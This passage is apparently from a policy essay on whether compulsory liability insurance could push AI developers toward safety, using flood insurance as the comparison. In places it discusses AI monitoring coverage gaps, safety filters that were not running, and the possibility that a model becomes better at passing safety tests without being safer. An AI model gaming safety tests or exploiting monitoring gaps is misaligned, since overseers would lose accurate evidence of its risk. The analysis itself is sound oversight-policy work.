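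With full cover, the measure pays for itself as long as the premium reflects at least 60 percent of the improvement, so the price can be somewhat inaccurate. Partial cover can also be enough, because the developer's own assets are at risk too. A policy limit of $70 billion would be just enough to justify the measure, and a limit of $150 billion would give the developer the full $100 million reward.

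### Liability caps and free backstops

If Congress capped the developer's liability at $20 billion and the developer insured all of it, the reward would fall to $10 million, less than the developer would gain with no insurance and no cap. The $20 billion policy in the table gives a larger reward because, without a cap, the developer can still lose its own $50 billion.

A free government backstop for losses above $20 billion has the same effect as the cap if it also releases the developer from liability for those losses. If the government instead pays the victims and then recovers what it can from the developer, the reward stays at $35 million.

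These are the AI equivalents of flood subsidies, and the remedy is to charge for them. If the government charged a risk-based premium for the layer between $20 billion and $200 billion, the measure would cut that charge by $90 million and the private premium by $10 million, so the developer would again receive the full reward. Trout has proposed a similar government programme. For a disaster that threatened humanity's survival, the premium would really be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety.

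The history of flood insurance suggests that lawmakers might not keep the charge high enough. Congress reversed much of its 2012 reform within two years, after homeowners complained. If lawmakers want to reduce developers' costs, a fixed payment would again be better than a discount. In the example, a yearly payment of $100 million would help the developer as much as covering half its original premium, but would keep the reward at $100 million instead of cutting it to $50 million.

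### Low policy limits

A developer probably couldn't buy the full cover in the table. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, based on the largest programmes companies buy today. A $200 billion claim would use up about 18 percent of the $1.1 trillion that American property and casualty insurers hold to absorb unexpected losses of every kind. OpenAI's reported cover of about $300 million would raise the reward in the example from $25 million to only $25.15 million.

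Flood policies have low limits too, but the homeowner bears much of the loss above the limit and so still has a reason to prevent it. In the AI example, the public bears most of the loss above the limit.

Developers could add layers of cover by pooling their money, as reactor owners do. This would help victims, but its effect on safety depends on how the developers share the cost. If five developers split the bill equally after an accident, each would gain only a fifth of what its own safety measures saved the pool. Each would gain more from those measures if the pool charged it in advance according to its risk.

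### Captive insurers

If a developer bought its policy from a captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, the reward would stay at $25 million whatever the policy limit, because the developer and its insurer together could still lose only the same $50 billion. A homeowner who puts money in a savings account instead of buying flood insurance is in a similar position.

Reinsurance partly solves the problem. If the captive passed $10 billion of the risk to an outside reinsurer that priced it accurately, the reward would rise to $30 million. A law could therefore count only the reinsured part of a captive's policy towards the required cover. This would be less strict than Trout's proposal to bar captives that insure only their parent.

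### Expected government rescue

Flood victims may expect disaster aid, and a developer's owners may expect the government to save their company. If the uninsured developer in the example thought there was a 50 percent chance of a rescue that preserved its assets, the reward would halve to $12.5 million.

Trout argues that this expectation of government help is plausible if a disaster is big enough to need an emergency response and the government considers the AI industry vital to the economy or national security. The government could provide emergency services, aid to victims, or generous loans and contracts that help the developer recover, rather than an obvious bailout.

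A disaster could also turn the government against the industry. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, a backlash slowed or stopped the business of nuclear companies in the United States and Japan. A developer that expects to lose its licence or its customers has more reason to be careful than the formula implies. Trout also looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the government gave the companies responsible quite limited help.

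Compulsory insurance reduces the problem of expected government bailouts by making developers pay in advance for help they might otherwise get free. But if the policy limit is $20 billion, they can still hope that the government will cover any liability above that. A law could require the government to recover its costs from the company before shareholders received anything. But as homeowners know, governments often find it hard to refuse aid after a disaster, whatever they said beforehand.

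### Lower premiums for small developers

Lawmakers may want to protect small developers from high premiums, as Congress has protected homeowners. Suppose a developer with only $1 billion in assets could cause the same $200 billion of harm. Without insurance, the safety measure would gain it just $500,000 a year. A full-risk premium would cost it $200 million a year, about twice the annualised revenue that Trout reports for the AI company Cohere in 2025.

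If the government capped the premium at $20 million, the developer would pay $20 million with or without the measure, so the measure would save it nothing. The old flood discount for houses built before the first map had the same flaw. A 90 percent discount would preserve $10 million of the reward. A fixed payment or a grant for safety work would be better than a cap or a percentage discount.

Most small developers shouldn't need this help, because an accurate premium would already be lower if they train less capable models. If a small company's model is as dangerous as a large company's, a premium it can't afford may be a good reason not to build the model.

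An annual cap on premium increases would probably do more harm in AI than in flood insurance. A developer's risk could double when it releases a new model, but under an 18 percent cap its premium would take at least five yearly increases to catch up.

### Measuring a developer's care

A surveyor can measure the height of a house, and that measurement stays accurate for years. Nobody has a similar measurement for how carefully a company trains, tests and controls an AI model. Recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggest how much an insurer might learn if a developer gave it good access.

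In October 2026, METR reported several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. It estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of the activity of agents using OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

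An insurer could give a developer a discount for monitoring more of its agents' activity, since the insurer can measure the percentage monitored. But to set the right discount, it would also need to know how much the extra monitoring reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Flood insurers can estimate the effect of elevating a house by comparing claims from high and low houses, but AI insurers have no catastrophes from which to make a similar estimate for monitoring.

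An insurer also needs to check that a safeguard is running, not just that it exists. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on those chats over about eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, Anthropic could have truthfully told an insurer that it had such filters. Contractors may have been unlikely to misuse the models, and Anthropic disclosed the gap itself.

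### What deeper access revealed

METR's most thorough review of Anthropic concerned how fast the company is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which an insurer selling a policy worth billions of dollars could easily afford.

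METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR clearly learned from its access, since its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even so, its high figure was more than twice its low one. An insurer equally unsure about a developer's risk could struggle to tell a developer that had halved its risk from one that had done nothing, unless it could check the safety measure directly.

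Speed of progress is also probably easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe, because METR could compare benchmark scores over time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up its rivals. An insurer that promised secrecy might see the same evidence as METR, so these cuts would not necessarily prevent accurate pricing. But outside experts could not check the price, and the insurer would have trouble buying reinsurance from companies that hadn't seen the evidence.

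Public statements can be a poor substitute. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but said in the private version of its report that a speed-up of more than a factor of two was plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it covered, so an insurer pricing newer models could not simply reuse it.

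A developer can pose a low risk without being careful. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training. A low premium based on that judgment would reward the developer for having a weaker model and give it little information about which safeguards were worth buying.

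METR had less access for this review. It worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing. If the law required developers to carry insurance, an insurer would have more leverage than METR had, because it could refuse to cover a developer that would not show it the evidence. It would lose that leverage if the developer could find a less demanding insurer.

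### Why access may not be enough

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of humans losing control of AI. Developers publish safety test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing the tests. Flood insurers don't have this problem when they measure a house's elevation, because the prospect of a survey doesn't change it. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. On this view, outsiders should focus on producing and publishing better evidence before they try to certify anything.

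An insurer could help pay for that research, but until it succeeds, the price could be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Weil expects insurers to judge risk honestly because they would lose money by underestimating it, but that loss could take years to appear. An insurer that charged for a 0.1 percent yearly risk when the true risk was 0.2 percent would still have about a 98 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, it would look more efficient than a rival that charged the right price. Publishing the evidence would let other experts find the mistake sooner.

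Insurers can probably price some parts of a developer's risk before they can price the whole. They could check whether filters are running, how many agents the developer monitors and how well it protects its models from theft. Developers could then spend money on whatever earned a discount and neglect safety work that is harder to measure. FEMA's machinery discount has a similar flaw on a smaller scale, since policyholders don't get it for some cheap measures that would prevent damage.

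### Premiums beside revenue

Even an accurate premium might be too small to influence a fast-growing company. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, according to Trout. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI kept growing at its current rate, it would take in roughly $40 billion to $50 billion in 2026.

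Full cover for the hypothetical developer would cost $200 million a year, or half a percent of revenue if its annual revenue were $40 billion. Adopting the safety measure would save it a net $40 million a year, which is about nine hours of revenue.

Real insurers would charge much more than their expected claims. A $2 billion policy covers only 1 percent of the harm in the example, so a premium equal to expected claims would be $2 million a year, and the safety measure would cut it by $1 million. But at the rates insurers quoted to Trout for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million. If the insurer halved that price because the measure halved the risk, the developer would save $60 million to $100 million, enough to pay for the measure.

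An expensive policy could therefore influence a developer more than the policy's size suggests. However, much of the high price would compensate the insurer for not knowing the risk, and a safety measure might not reduce that uncertainty. A developer might get a bigger discount by letting the insurer examine its models more closely than by adding a safety measure.

The estimate of the danger matters even more. If the developer's yearly chance of causing the catastrophe were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, full cover at a fair price would cost $2 billion a year, and halving the risk would save $1 billion of that. A small reward for reducing the risk is appropriate when the danger is small, so a small premium is a weakness only if the insurer has underestimated the danger.

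### The value of releasing a model first

A safety measure that delays a release can cost a developer much more than the measure's price. A company whose revenue triples every year grows by almost 10 percent a month. If it takes in $40 billion a year, one month's growth adds about $3.8 billion to its yearly revenue. Delaying one model would not normally cost the company a whole month's growth, but losing 3 percent of that $3.8 billion would outweigh the largest reward in the table.

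Trout argues that the race between AI developers weakens only some kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot gives false answers, so a developer can win business by making its model more reliable. They are much less likely to notice when a developer reduces a tiny chance of catastrophe. Start-ups face extra pressure because falling behind could put them out of business long before a rare accident would.

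Trout argues that developers neglect rare dangers, citing reports that some rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after releasing the model. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers said that safety research deserved more priority. Both findings are consistent with this argument, but neither shows how much more the companies should spend on safety.

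Trout doubts that potential bankruptcy is the main reason AI developers take too little care. If a law made OpenAI and xAI keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a possible accident, Trout suspects that their chief executives would act much as they do now. This is an intuition, but if it is right, making developers pay for all the harm they cause would remove just one of several such reasons.

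Developers can still delay their work despite competition. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. There is no sign that an insurance premium influenced either decision. The companies may have feared further incidents, stricter laws or damage to their reputations.

An insurer could do more about the race between developers by setting conditions than by changing its price. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model may see a rival release first, but it would not lose its place if every developer's policy required the same tests. This works only if all the leading developers need the same insurer, or if the law makes their insurers impose the same conditions. Even then, the conditions would not slow down a foreign rival that needed no insurance.

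### How a developer could avoid the premium

Homeowners who disliked higher premiums often cancelled their flood policies. An insurance mandate would prevent an AI developer from doing the same, but the developer could still try to relocate, insure itself or give up the activity.

A developer would gain little by moving its offices abroad if the law applied to every company that sold its models in the country. Shipping shows how such a rule can work. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, wherever their owners are based. When the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for Iranian oil cargoes in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying them and Iran's oil exports fell sharply, according to CSIS.

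Governments could similarly make large customers and cloud-computing companies check that a developer is insured. But software is much easier to move than oil. People can copy a model once its developer releases it for download, and a model that a foreign company runs for foreign customers could still harm people in other countries.

Large developers would have a strong reason to seek permission to self-insure. At a price of 2 percent of the policy limit, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million a year, while expected claims in the example are only $20 million. A developer that believed its own estimate of the risk would consider that very poor value. By contrast, most owners of repeatedly flooded houses who cancelled their insurance had been paying less than their expected claims. If the law accepted proof of assets instead of a policy, the reward for the developer in the example would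 fall back to $25 million.

The remaining option is to stop, either by closing the company or by not releasing a particular model. Few giant developers would close over a premium worth 1 percent of their revenue. A smaller company might close or sell its model to a larger one. As with Texas oil wells, such a sale would improve safety only if the buyer were more careful or better able to pay for any harm.

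If one developer cancels a dangerous model, a rival may soon build a similar one. Total risk then falls only if the rival also has to buy insurance and takes more care. A pause can still be useful if researchers spend the time finding better safeguards, but people lose whatever benefits the model would have brought.

Insurers could also withdraw. If the law required insurance to train a frontier model and every insurer refused to sell it, the requirement would become a ban. That might be the right result for a very dangerous model, but a poor one if insurers refused only because they did not understand the technology. A mandate would therefore need a rule for that situation, such as temporary government cover at a high price.

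### Where the comparison with homeowners fails

In several respects, a developer should respond more strongly to risk-based pricing than a homeowner does. Accurately priced insurance would quadruple the hypothetical developer's incentive to take care, but add little or nothing to that of a homeowner, who already bears most of the cost of a flood.

Developers also have the money and staff to respond to premiums. Many homeowners do not know their own deductible, and some cannot afford flood protection that would pay for itself. A large AI company can hire people to study its policy and can negotiate a discount for a safety measure the insurer had not considered. Because there are so few developers, an insurer could also examine each one more closely than FEMA could examine each of millions of houses.

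Safety work on an AI model may be better value than raising a house, which protects only one building. Fixing a fault in a model protects everyone who uses the model or might be harmed by it.

Other differences mean that the flood evidence overstates how well risk-based pricing would work for AI developers. A developer that delays a release to make it safer could lose business to a faster competitor, a risk homeowners don't face when they spend a year raising a house. Insurers also have fewer AI claims to learn from than the thousands available for floods, and a developer's own research can change the insured risk several times a year. A company can also hide a worrying test result more easily than a homeowner can hide the height of a house.

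Homeowners have persuaded Congress to keep flood insurance premiums low, and a few rich AI developers may have more influence over the rules than millions of homeowners do. Developers could press for liability caps, cheap backstops and the right to use captive insurers, each of which would weaken the price signal.

Finally, flood insurance pays for losses that society can survive, whereas no commercial insurer could cover human extinction. Trout hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction. A premium gives the developer no reason to reduce any extinction risk that those measures would leave unchanged, because no court would be left to hold anyone liable.
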